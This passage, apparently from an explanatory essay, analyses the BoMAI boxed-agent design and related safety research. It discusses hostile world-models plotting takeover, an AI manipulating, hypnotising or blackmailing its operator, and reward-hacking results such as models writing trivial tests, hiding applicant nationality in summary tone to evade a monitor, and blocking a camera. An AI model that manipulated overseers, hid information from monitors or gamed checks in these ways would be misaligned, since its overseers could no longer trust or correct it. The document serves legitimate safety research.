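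This is very weak evidence. A network good enough to beat the median is far from the near-perfect world-models in the assumption. At least half the programs used methods such as deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the value of actions or picks them, and does not predict what will happen next. Programmers' habits probably affected the widths too, since three of the ten networks have a width of 64, a conventional choice. The two versions of a walking task called BipedalWalker both have 24 variables, but the network for the harder version was four times as wide, so something other than the size of the environment clearly affected the width.

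The tasks are also largely unrelated to one another, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus some of its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data on this and "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

### The amnesia chamber

BoMAI's original design dealt with the same problem partly by physical means, using an "amnesia antechamber" that would make the operator forget the episode. Comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* refer to a random choice between two branches, "forget" and "not forget".

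At that stage, the starting weights penalised the time a world-model spent computing during each episode. A model that counted later tampering would have to compute what happened after the episode before determining whether the operator would remember anything, so some of that computation would be wasted on the wrong branch. The "Useless Computation Assumption" was that this waste would make such a model slower than a benign one.

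David Krueger won one of the prizes Cohen had offered for comments by questioning whether simulating later events was useless for predicting the reward. An operator deciding what reward to give thinks about what will happen later, so simulating those events might help a model predict the operator's decision. Cohen replied that the operator would not imagine everything the model needed to know about the future, so at least some of the computation spent simulating it would still be wasted.

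Krueger's point is weaker against the later design. The operator's thoughts are part of the room, so even a benign model may have to store a rough picture of the outside world as the operator imagines it. A model that takes later tampering into account must also store what will actually happen outside, which the operator's guesses may predict poorly.

The version published in February 2020 dropped the chamber and introduced the penalty on memory. In a note added to the forum post, Cohen called the new starting weights "totally different, and much better". The Space Requirements Assumption replaced two of the earlier assumptions. Designers also no longer had to build a device that reliably erased recent memories, or explain how anyone would benefit from advice the operator had forgotten. However, this part of the safety argument now depends entirely on the algorithm, because no feature of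 the building makes the agent less likely to adopt a model that counts later tampering.

### World-models with aims of their own

Dai and Paul Christiano suggested that a world-model could be dangerous in a stranger way, by containing an intelligent being that predicts BoMAI's observations in order to influence what BoMAI does. They were criticising the first draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which favoured world-models with short descriptions and penalised computing time. Dai's argument won $120, the largest prize in the discussion of the paper.

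A program that predicts people quickly and accurately may need a long list of shortcuts. Dai pointed out that a much shorter program might simulate an alien superintelligence that could discover the shortcuts itself. If the superintelligence realised that its predictions were guiding an agent in another world, it could predict accurately until the model containing it had the most weight. It could then use false predictions to make BoMAI send a message that manipulated the operator and helped the superintelligence take over our world.

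Cohen replied that simulating aliens who run a prediction algorithm must be slower than running the algorithm directly. Dai answered that the program with the aliens could still be shorter. An ordinary computer takes exponentially long to simulate quantum physics, so a time penalty mild enough for BoMAI ever to adopt a true model of the physical world would be too mild to rule out the aliens.

Christiano made a related argument about scientific reasoning. The laws of physics may have a short description, while a fast approximation to them has a long one. A program that reasons like a scientist can start with the short description and work out the approximation. This gives it an advantage over one that must include the approximation from the start. Cohen thought "do science" would still be shorter than "do science and later betray the user". They did not settle whether a program could reason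 this well without having aims of its own. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate his draft before the limit at about one in five, which he accepted was very high.

Christiano also pointed out that the draft penalised a Turing machine for its running time but ignored the time needed to produce the machine's description. A few extra bits could therefore specify a machine that contained a table of ready-made predictions for a vast number of episodes, and the time penalty would have no effect until the table ran out. Cohen agreed, and in the May 2019 version he made each machine's starting weight depend on its number of states.

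The 2020 design addresses some of these objections. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one with modest memory given exponential time, so a penalty on memory does not count heavily against quantum physics. The 2021 version also counts internal states as space, so it heavily penalises a huge table of predictions. But neither version penalises anything a world-model does between episodes, when it has unlimited time and memory. A simulated civilisation could do all its planning then and leave a compact set of predictions on the short tape.

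Another commenter gave an example of how this could matter. A world-model predicts the mentor's actions correctly. It also predicts the true reward for one other action, chosen for its effect on the outside world, and a reward of zero for all the rest. If the chosen action is at least as good as the mentor's best, BoMAI takes it and receives the reward it expected. It never tries the others, so it never discovers that the zeros are false. The commenter noted that such a model might run faster than the true one because it doesn't have to simulate what the rejected actions would do. Cohen replied that his assumption ruled out any model of this kind whose choice of action depended on outside effects.

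In the 2020 design, this model could choose the action between episodes without adding to its counted space use. It would then need a few cells on the short tape to recognise the action, but it might save cells if the actions it rejected were those whose effects took the most memory to simulate. The Space Requirements Assumption implies that it must use more space than the true model overall. Cohen and colleagues' intuition that modelling outside events during an episode takes extra space does not establish this, because this model does its outside calculations between episodes.

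BoMAI uses only the world-model with the most weight, which gives it some protection because hostile models cannot combine their influence. Cohen bet that if an agent instead averaged its models' predictions, a group of hostile models with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight could take over the world.

### What could happen before the limit

None of these results gives a date by which BoMAI will be safe. They allow any finite number of dangerous episodes, and even one successful attempt to seize power could do unacceptable harm.

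A forum post called *How BoMAI Might fail* illustrates this with an imaginary angel. BoMAI tries a plan that would let it take over the world after the episode, and the angel stops the plan just as the episode ends. The angel stops each further attempt until BoMAI learns that such plans earn no extra reward. The angel needs to intervene only a finite number of times, but in reality there is no angel, and the first plan may succeed. According to the post, BoMAI would give up such plans more slowly if they reduced its reward very little.

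The theorem permits what the story describes, though Cohen and colleagues designed the starting weights to avoid this kind of trial and error. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one participant pointed out that a much simpler design could satisfy a theorem about the limit. A model that led BoMAI to tamper with its memory, and wrongly predicted the result, would lose weight each time, so this could happen only a finite number of times. Cohen said he had wanted safety to follow "from reasons that don't require dangerous behavior in the interim".

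The proof partly achieves this. The gambler's bound applies from the first episode, so with a small enough $\beta$, BoMAI will probably never select a model that uses more space than the true model. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, the remaining danger comes from models not yet accurate enough for the assumption to cover.

That period could be very long. The accuracy requirement covers the entire future, and any practical model of a human operator would be an approximation. Cohen acknowledged that BoMAI, as described in his first draft, might "basically never" use a fully accurate model on a human timescale. He expected it to behave well with the best approximations available, but the theorem does not prove that it would. An approximate model of both the room and the outside world could use less memory than a perfect model of the room alone.

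Leaving the mentor in charge for longer at the start would not solve the problem. Cohen considered this for the first draft and found that BoMAI has to act for itself before its predictions about its own behaviour can become accurate. So BoMAI might still be dangerous for a period after the mentor stepped back. He compared it to a self-driving car, which is dangerous when confused.

Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason to expect safety much earlier. BoMAI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward for the episode once someone opens the door early, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. BoMAI would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Cohen wrote in his forum post that he suspected BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole lifetime.

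The mentor's demonstrations would correct a model that expected the operator to keep giving rewards after leaving, but not the model that expects a bribed technician to alter the record, because that model also predicts zeros when the door opens early. Cohen told the forum that he could not think of a world-model that might plausibly be both favored during the uncertain period and dangerous. He did not think this should count for much, since it had taken him months to notice the model that counts later tampering.

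## What harm can follow once the operator leaves the room?

Even if the room is perfect and BoMAI plans with a benign world-model, the operator leaves at the end of each episode remembering what BoMAI wrote, and may act on it or repeat it to other people. The designers intend this, because BoMAI's work is useless until somebody takes it out of the room.

The safety theorem covers BoMAI's motives but not the effects its text may have outside the room. Cohen's first draft used "benign" for an agent with no outside aims. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai objected that this was an odd word for an agent that would hack its operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator, and later versions use "unambitious" instead.

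### Answers that convince without being correct

The operator must score an answer before anyone can test it, so BoMAI's reward depends on how good the answer looks. Suppose BoMAI could submit either of two research proposals. One would work but looks dull, and the operator would give it 0.7. The other has a flaw that the operator wouldn't notice, and would get 0.9. BoMAI submits the flawed one, even if its world-model correctly predicts that the experiment will fail.

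Mistakes that arise this way are worse than random ones. Obvious flaws lower BoMAI's reward, so it avoids them, and the flaws that remain are the ones this operator can't see. A more capable agent can search through more proposals, so its mistakes may be harder to spot.

BoMAI may also give a wrong answer because of what the operator would do after hearing the right one. In Dai's medical emergency example, BoMAI answers no to keep the operator in the room, and the operator could die as a result. BoMAI would still count as unambitious because it had no objective outside the room.

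Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correctness. They argue that this kind of deception isn't dangerous, so designers can tinker with the system until it works, as they do with current AI.

That is reasonable for a cancer treatment, which researchers would test in a laboratory before giving it to patients. But Cohen also wrote on the forum that he would naturally ask BoMAI how to make a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions, and in the next episode ask why that design would fail. If neither episode exposed a flaw in the design and somebody built it, there might be no chance to fix it afterwards. The safety of this approach depends on how people test an answer before acting on it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

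Paul Christiano objected that someone who relied on answers that merely look good would quickly fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. This disadvantage would tempt BoMAI's owners to use something else, though it wouldn't make BoMAI itself more dangerous.

### Manipulation and blackmail

BoMAI can also raise its reward by influencing the operator instead of doing the task. When Cohen asked Dai how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way to earn reward, Dai put the chance above 90%, provided the episode and the answers were long enough. He was less worried about literal hypnosis than about BoMAI persuading the operator of a worldview in which AI systems deserve high rewards. It might also produce a series of answers that feel extremely insightful and leave the operator wanting more.

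In the running example, an episode has 10 timesteps and honest work earns 0.8 at each, for a total of 8. Suppose BoMAI spends three timesteps on manipulation, and the operator gives 0.5 for each of those and then 1 for each of the other seven. The total is 1.5 + 7 = 8.5, which is more than BoMAI would earn through honest work.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail the more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. The damage wouldn't affect its reward, so it would have no reason to disarm the threat afterwards.

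"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" gives two reasons to think that a threat from BoMAI to its operator isn't extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does there, knowingly or unknowingly. An operator who receives a threat can go home and do nothing, and then BoMAI's actions in that episode have no effect on the world. Second, a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat BoMAI could make.

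The first reply works well against a threat to cause new harm. If BoMAI writes code that will wreck a power grid and demands full marks for the fix, the operator can leave the code unused. The reply works less well if the harm will happen anyway. Suppose engineers are running software from an earlier episode, and BoMAI notices a dangerous flaw in it that nobody intended. BoMAI could offer to explain the flaw in exchange for full marks. Doing nothing after leaving the room wouldn't protect the operator from this harm. Refusing would leave the operator no worse off than someone who hadn't consulted BoMAI that day, but most people would give BoMAI full marks to learn about the flaw.

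The second reply limits the scale of the harm but doesn't rule out smaller threats. For example, BoMAI could threaten to tell the operator something deeply upsetting, which it could do without help from anyone outside.

### Ideas that spread although nothing selected them to spread

An operator's new beliefs can also affect other people. *How BoMAI Might fail* describes a scenario in which BoMAI finds a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AI systems want. Convincing the operator of this would be an excellent way to get high rewards. If the operator then goes home and repeats the argument, it could go viral, even though BoMAI gains nothing from its spread.

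Dai similarly worried that bad and extremely persuasive ideas might spread and permanently limit what humanity could achieve, perhaps by preventing people from solving important moral and philosophical problems. He didn't expect the operator to take over the world.

Cohen's main reply was that surprising things tend to happen when something is optimising for them, and by default don't happen otherwise. An agent that set out to spread a ruinous idea would probably succeed, but BoMAI is only optimising to please one person in a closed room. He thought it plausible that operators would become devoted to BoMAI, but most people with an unusual motive can't cause a catastrophe, and BoMAI has no reason to teach them how.

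Cohen also suggested looking at history. For Dai's scenario to happen, an idea would have to spread to enough powerful people and give them values bad enough to rule out even a satisfactory future. He didn't think even Christianity had been contagious enough, or incompatible enough with a good future, to do this.

BoMAI does optimise for something closely related to spreading, which weakens the argument about optimisation. An idea that wins over one person will often appeal to others. Cohen described technological progress as a side effect of satisfying the operator. The design depends on such side effects being common, so it would be inconsistent to assume that harmful ones are rare.

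Still, once an idea has convinced the operator, the operator must convince other people without BoMAI's skill. If each believer convinces an average of 0.7 others, the idea dies out after reaching about three people, including the operator. If the average is 1.5, the tenth round of retelling adds about 58 believers. BoMAI has no reason to push the average above 1, and for most ideas it presumably stays below that. But people listen to the kind of operator Cohen has in mind, such as an eminent cancer researcher.

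A catastrophe from any one episode therefore seems unlikely, but Cohen's argument doesn't establish how unlikely, and people would use a successful design many times. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 per episode, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes would be almost 10%. Cohen compared BoMAI to the first nuclear reactions, when people were right to wonder whether the heat might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that a generally intelligent agent would probably cause unprecedented mental states in people, and that it would be right to wonder whether those could be catastrophic.

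### Experiments on persuasion

The best-known evidence on whether text can persuade a reader who is determined to resist comes from the "AI box" role-playing games. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, played the AI in the first two. The other player, called the gatekeeper, had to keep talking to him for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper refused to release him, and he won both. He later played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*.

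Yudkowsky described such results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. He also played only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them.

The games also have little bearing on BoMAI because of how Yudkowsky defined a win. The AI won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decided to release it, so persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine didn't count. BoMAI gains nothing from being released, but its operator always leaves having seen whatever was on the screen, so a dangerous blueprint is the relevant risk. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which such a "Trojan Horse gift" would count as a win, but left it to others to try.

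*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

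The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. The table compares the human persuaders' effects with those of a neutral, non-political chat, then gives the AI systems' lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
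| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a neutral chat, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

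The AI seems to have had an advantage because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This supports the worry that an operator will reward convincing answers whether or not they are correct, although BoMAI's operator would often be an expert in the subject.

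We can learn less about manipulation from the experiment. A shift of about 13 points on a policy question is much weaker than devotion, and the AI systems were arguing for set positions rather than trying to earn high scores. The participants hadn't trained to resist persuasion and didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, whereas BoMAI's operator would know and could prepare. On the other hand, the operator might read BoMAI's text for ten hours instead of 14 minutes, and BoMAI is supposed to become far more capable than any current system.

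The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation. This is mildly reassuring about ideas that need years to spread, but less so about an operator who acts on an idea the same evening. The experiments didn't measure whether participants passed on what they had heard, so they provide no estimate of how many people an operator would convince.

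### Changing what the operator reads

Dai suggested limiting the length of answers and the number of exchanges in an episode. In the numerical example, BoMAI gives up 0.9 in reward over the three timesteps it spends on manipulation, and gains 0.2 at each timestep after that. In an episode of $m$ timesteps, manipulation pays when

$$1.5 + (m - 3) > 0.8m, \quad \text{that is, when } m > 7.5.$$

An episode of seven timesteps would therefore be too short for this BoMAI to gain from manipulating the operator. But a more persuasive agent might need only one timestep to manipulate the operator, and could then gain from doing so in an episode of four. Hackenburg and colleagues' result suggests that shorter, slower messages would also help, although they changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even with these limits, the AI in their study was as persuasive as an elite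 debater. Such restrictions would also make BoMAI much less useful, because nobody can fit a research proposal and its reasoning into 50 words. An operator with less time to ask questions is also more likely to miss a flaw.

Cohen proposed adding a second operator. A partition would divide the room, and the second operator would watch the first for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate. The second operator's only power would be to end the episode, which would make BoMAI lose its remaining rewards.

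This precaution gives BoMAI an incentive to avoid manipulation that looks like hypnosis, but not manipulation that looks like ordinary enthusiasm. An operator who has just read a brilliant proposal may behave much like one who has just adopted a strange philosophy. A second operator who stops both will lose some of the design's best work, while one who stops neither will add little protection.

Cohen saw the second operator as one of many changes that designers could make after a failure. Dai replied that repeated repairs carry their own risk. Suppose BoMAI has ten equally likely ways to manipulate an operator, one of which would be catastrophic. Designers who abandon the project after the first incident face a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they block each method as it appears and carry on through five incidents, the chance is 50%. Cohen said this didn't seem right to him because he still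 didn't think manipulation for the sake of marks was very dangerous, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

### Improving the marking

Cohen and colleagues suggest getting correct answers by sending in better judges. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, a team that has learned from the failure goes in to hear a new one. The team then spends a second episode hearing BoMAI's strongest case against the new proposal. If that case persuades them, they return better equipped to judge later proposals.

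Dai pointed out that BoMAI would also choose its criticism to sound good, so the team would need another episode to hear the case against the criticism, and so on. If every argument has three plausible objections, following them to a depth of five takes 363 episodes, or about a year at one a day. Cohen agreed the number grows exponentially. He hoped judges would become better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, until correct reasoning was the easiest way for BoMAI to convince them. Dai thought people might have many blind spots, which BoMAI would exploit one after another. The method is slow, and it means more people leave the room with BoMAI's ideas. It works only if the team notices failures soon enough to learn from them.

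A debate between two AI systems in the room would let the systems search for objections themselves, since each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. It might also make the judge less likely to become devoted to either one. But Dai asked what the judge should do if a debater about to lose claimed that its opponent was hacking the judge's mind, since reading the opponent's reply might then be a mistake.

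Cohen first suggested that the judge stop reading the opponent's text and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai replied that a debater could then attack the judge's mind and still win 75% of the time if its opponent raised the alarm. The rule would also reward false alarms, because a debater that was certain to lose could raise its chances from 0 to 25% by making one.

Cohen then said the accuser should have to explain what was wrong with the opponent's text while the judge kept reading both sides. This works only if exposing an attempt to confuse the judge is easier than making one. Dai compared the alternative to a buffer overflow. If some string of words could take over a person's mind in that way, the explanation would come too late. Neither knew how to check the assumption without putting a person in the room. Even if it holds, debate is useful only for questions a judge can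 settle by hearing two sides.

An automatic grader removes the person whom BoMAI might manipulate during the episode. For example, flattery would not raise the score from Cohen's protein-testing apparatus. But BoMAI will still exploit any difference between what the grader measures and what people want, so a protein might bind perfectly to its target and be poisonous. Someone also has to take the result outside and decide what to do with it. The main drawback is that BoMAI could no longer do the tasks that justified having an operator.

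Cohen's variant that scores the operator's predictions rewards text that informs the operator, but he noticed that the text might not answer the operator's question. If the operator asked how to cure cancer, the agent might reply that the operator knows less about economics and teach that instead. Worse, under a careless scoring rule, the agent could advise the operator to predict that every treatment will fail, since most do. Cohen thought that choosing prediction tasks related to the question might help.

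Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" goes further by removing the incentive to influence a reader at all. The oracle answers a question, and a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer. If nobody will, a machine stores the answer and later scores it against what actually happened. If people do read it, the oracle receives a fixed reward of 0. With a probability $q$ that the answer goes unread, the expected reward is

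$$q \times \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{nobody reads the answer}].$$

Suppose a health service asks the oracle how many people will go to hospital with flu next winter. A frightening answer might lead readers to get vaccinated and so change the number. But the oracle can't earn reward by frightening them, because it earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. It must also be myopic, like BoMAI, or it might use an answer that people read to influence its rewards in later episodes.

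This restricts the oracle to questions whose outcomes a machine can eventually score. A research proposal doesn't qualify, because somebody has to read it and try it to find out how good it is. The forecasts also describe a world in which nobody has read them, so a warning may be wrong as soon as people act on it. If $q$ is 1%, the oracle receives a meaningful score for only one answer in a hundred. Raising $q$ gives it more to learn from, but the health service sees fewer of the answers it asked for.

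## Does the argument apply to agents trained as neural networks?

BoMAI is myopic by definition, because the formula it uses to choose a plan has no term for later episodes. Developers instead build today's agents from neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. After each batch of attempts, they shift the parameters so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. The network ends up with the tendencies that this process reinforced, and scoring it one episode at a time doesn't guarantee that it will act as if only the current episode mattered.

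No real computer could run BoMAI, but Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems will eventually adopt the features that make it unambitious, "with proper analysis and justification". The room and the door rule would carry over unchanged because they don't depend on the algorithm, but myopia is harder to transfer.

### How training on single episodes can favour effects on later ones

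Suppose a neural network takes BoMAI's place in the room and earns a total reward of 8 per episode for honest work. The network could end each proposal with a line that makes operators more generous once they have gone home and thought about it. This line lowers the current episode's total reward by 0.1 and raises the next episode's by 0.5. BoMAI would leave the line out, but whether training would remove it from the network's proposals depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit.

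A simple algorithm called REINFORCE shifts the parameters $\theta$ after each episode in the direction

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a),$$

where $R$ is the episode's reward and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. The higher the reward, the more the update favours that action. Now write $b$ for the part of $R$ that comes from operators' existing generosity, and suppose that it is the same whatever the network does in this episode. Its average contribution to the update is

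$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A generous operator raises the reward for every action equally, so on average the update favours none of them. The line still costs 0.1, and training gradually suppresses it.

Other algorithms don't have this property. Some keep a running average of the reward that followed each action, without recording the operator's state. The parameters change little between episodes, so a network that used the line last time will probably use it again, often on an operator whom earlier uses have already made more generous. The average for using the line then includes extra reward that earlier uses caused.

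Selection can have the same effect. Developers often train several versions of a network and continue with the one that scores best. A version that always uses the line averages 8 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 8.4 per episode, so it beats an honest version that averages 8. If use of the line appears in just one version, by chance or as a habit from earlier training, the developers will select that version without knowing why it did well, even if no single update favoured using the line.

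### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested both of these mechanisms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as though it would not. BoMAI's setup contains an incentive to influence later episodes, because the door opens between them, but the algorithm hides this incentive.

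Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Each timestep corresponds to one of BoMAI's episodes.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and costs 1 at the next timestep. A myopic agent should therefore defect every time, and an agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates. (The names are misleading here, since cooperating means sacrificing reward now to improve one's own later rewards.)

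Agents trained with REINFORCE to value only the current reward almost always defected, as the calculation above predicts. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often cooperated, although each agent's updates still ignored future rewards.

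This happened even when the program ranked the agents after every timestep, using only that timestep's reward. An agent that has been cooperating steadily scores 0 and one that has been defecting steadily scores −0.5, so ranking on a single timestep favours the cooperator. Developers therefore can't make selection myopic just by judging each version on a single episode, because the score for that episode already reflects what the same version did in earlier ones.

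Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed without any selection in 10 of 30 runs. Because an agent mostly repeats itself, it cooperated mainly after cooperating and defected mainly after defecting, which made the two actions look about equally good. However, Krueger and colleagues had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

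Context swapping, a remedy tested in the same experiments, rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that one agent's sacrifice benefits another. It eliminated the Q-learning failures and reduced most of the others to near the normal level. With small populations and copying at every timestep, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Designers could copy this by rotating several versions of a network through several sealed rooms. But the method assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, and the rooms could do so through the outside world they share. An operator devoted to one version could learn to recognise its style and reward it in whichever room it was in.

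In a third experiment, a simulated news service recommended articles to ten types of user, whose interests and loyalty changed with what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made the users change faster. Context swapping didn't help. The faster change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones changed their users less than recommenders trained without population-based training.

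These are toy systems, and the agent in the dilemma has only one adjustable parameter. The results show that a myopic update rule is not enough to make a training process myopic. They don't establish how often large networks would acquire such tendencies, or how large a sacrifice selection could sustain.

### Rewarding each step for how promising it looks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied myopia to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its horizon is even shorter than BoMAI's. Training reinforces each action only for the reward attached to that action:

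$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The network can learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a network earns a high total reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as BoMAI's designers to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the resulting state, immediate reward and approval, but not any later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control all of them.

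They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. Only the horizon differed.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Over ten runs, models trained the ordinary way wrote very easy tests and poor code that passed them. Models trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

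In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. For applicants with identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant's spare income neutrally but wrote that an English applicant's "extremely low margin" needed careful consideration. The monitor detected almost none of this. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's score stayed at about the best level possible without knowing the nationality.

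In the third environment, a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so an agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. A one-step agent with good approval signals pushed in one box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

This is good evidence that the horizon can determine whether a language model learns a hack that its overseer can't detect, though both language-model environments had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. In one run of the loan experiment, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results hardly changed. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning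 nationality, and this tendency apparently mattered more than that part of the reward.

The MONA paper also reports a fourth environment, which was left out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and ordinary training was supposed to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their opening bids, but never settled on one. Because there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent, the experiment couldn't show whether it helped.

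### What myopia costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a mistake at first, so an overseer would probably have given it low approval.

The loss depends on the overseer. If the approval for each action equals the reward that an optimal player could go on to earn, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If it equals what a human expert could go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid, agents with noisier approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a longer horizon made them more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose hacks people can usually detect and correct.

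### How approval differs from BoMAI's reward

BoMAI's operator and MONA's overseer both have to judge work by how promising it looks. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on results instead. They had a separate, fixed model finish each application and scored the summary by that model's decision. The hack returned, because the network learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed model's decision. BoMAI guards against the same kind of problem by requiring the operator to settle the reward before leaving to test a proposal.

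The two designs differ in how far ahead the agent looks. BoMAI maximizes its total reward over an episode, so it will accept lower rewards at first if this manipulates the operator into giving the maximum reward later. MONA would discourage the early messages in such a plan, since each earns less than honest work, unless the overseer mistakenly approved of them as groundwork. MONA does not protect against manipulation that takes only a single message. In the programming task, for example, a model could still cheat in one step by writing code that listed the expected answers.

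MONA also does not physically isolate the agent. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could take a long time to approve an action, or even commission a research project to assess it. If the action has already taken effect, the network could influence the assessors before they reach a verdict. To prevent this, the approval would have to be final before the action could affect the outside world. BoMAI meets this condition by ending the episode before the door to the operator's room can open.

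MONA's theorem also does not cover selection between versions of a network. If developers trained several networks with MONA but kept the one with the highest total reward, they could bring back the hacks that the short horizon had removed. Farquhar and colleagues say they chose training settings that worked for both methods, without tuning them to any particular measure.

### What BoMAI's designers have proposed since

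Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) generalize the problem of the stored reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell whether the goal is to produce what satisfied people or to receive the signal that they are satisfied. No observation can refute the second possibility, so the agent has a reason to take control of the signal.

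The abstract names five approaches to avoiding this: myopia, imitation learning, quantilization (settling for a fairly good action instead of the best), risk aversion, and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring people's goals from their behaviour). The paper discusses its authors' "biggest concerns" with these approaches, so by 2022 they saw myopia as one of several candidates. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

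In later work, Cohen and Hutter have looked for safety in keeping an agent close to human behaviour. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that even an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses an imitator that is also myopic as its standard example, because such an agent would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

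*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2025) examines a method that developers already use, which rewards an agent but penalises it for straying from a trusted "base policy". The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy would take with probability 1 in 1,000, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

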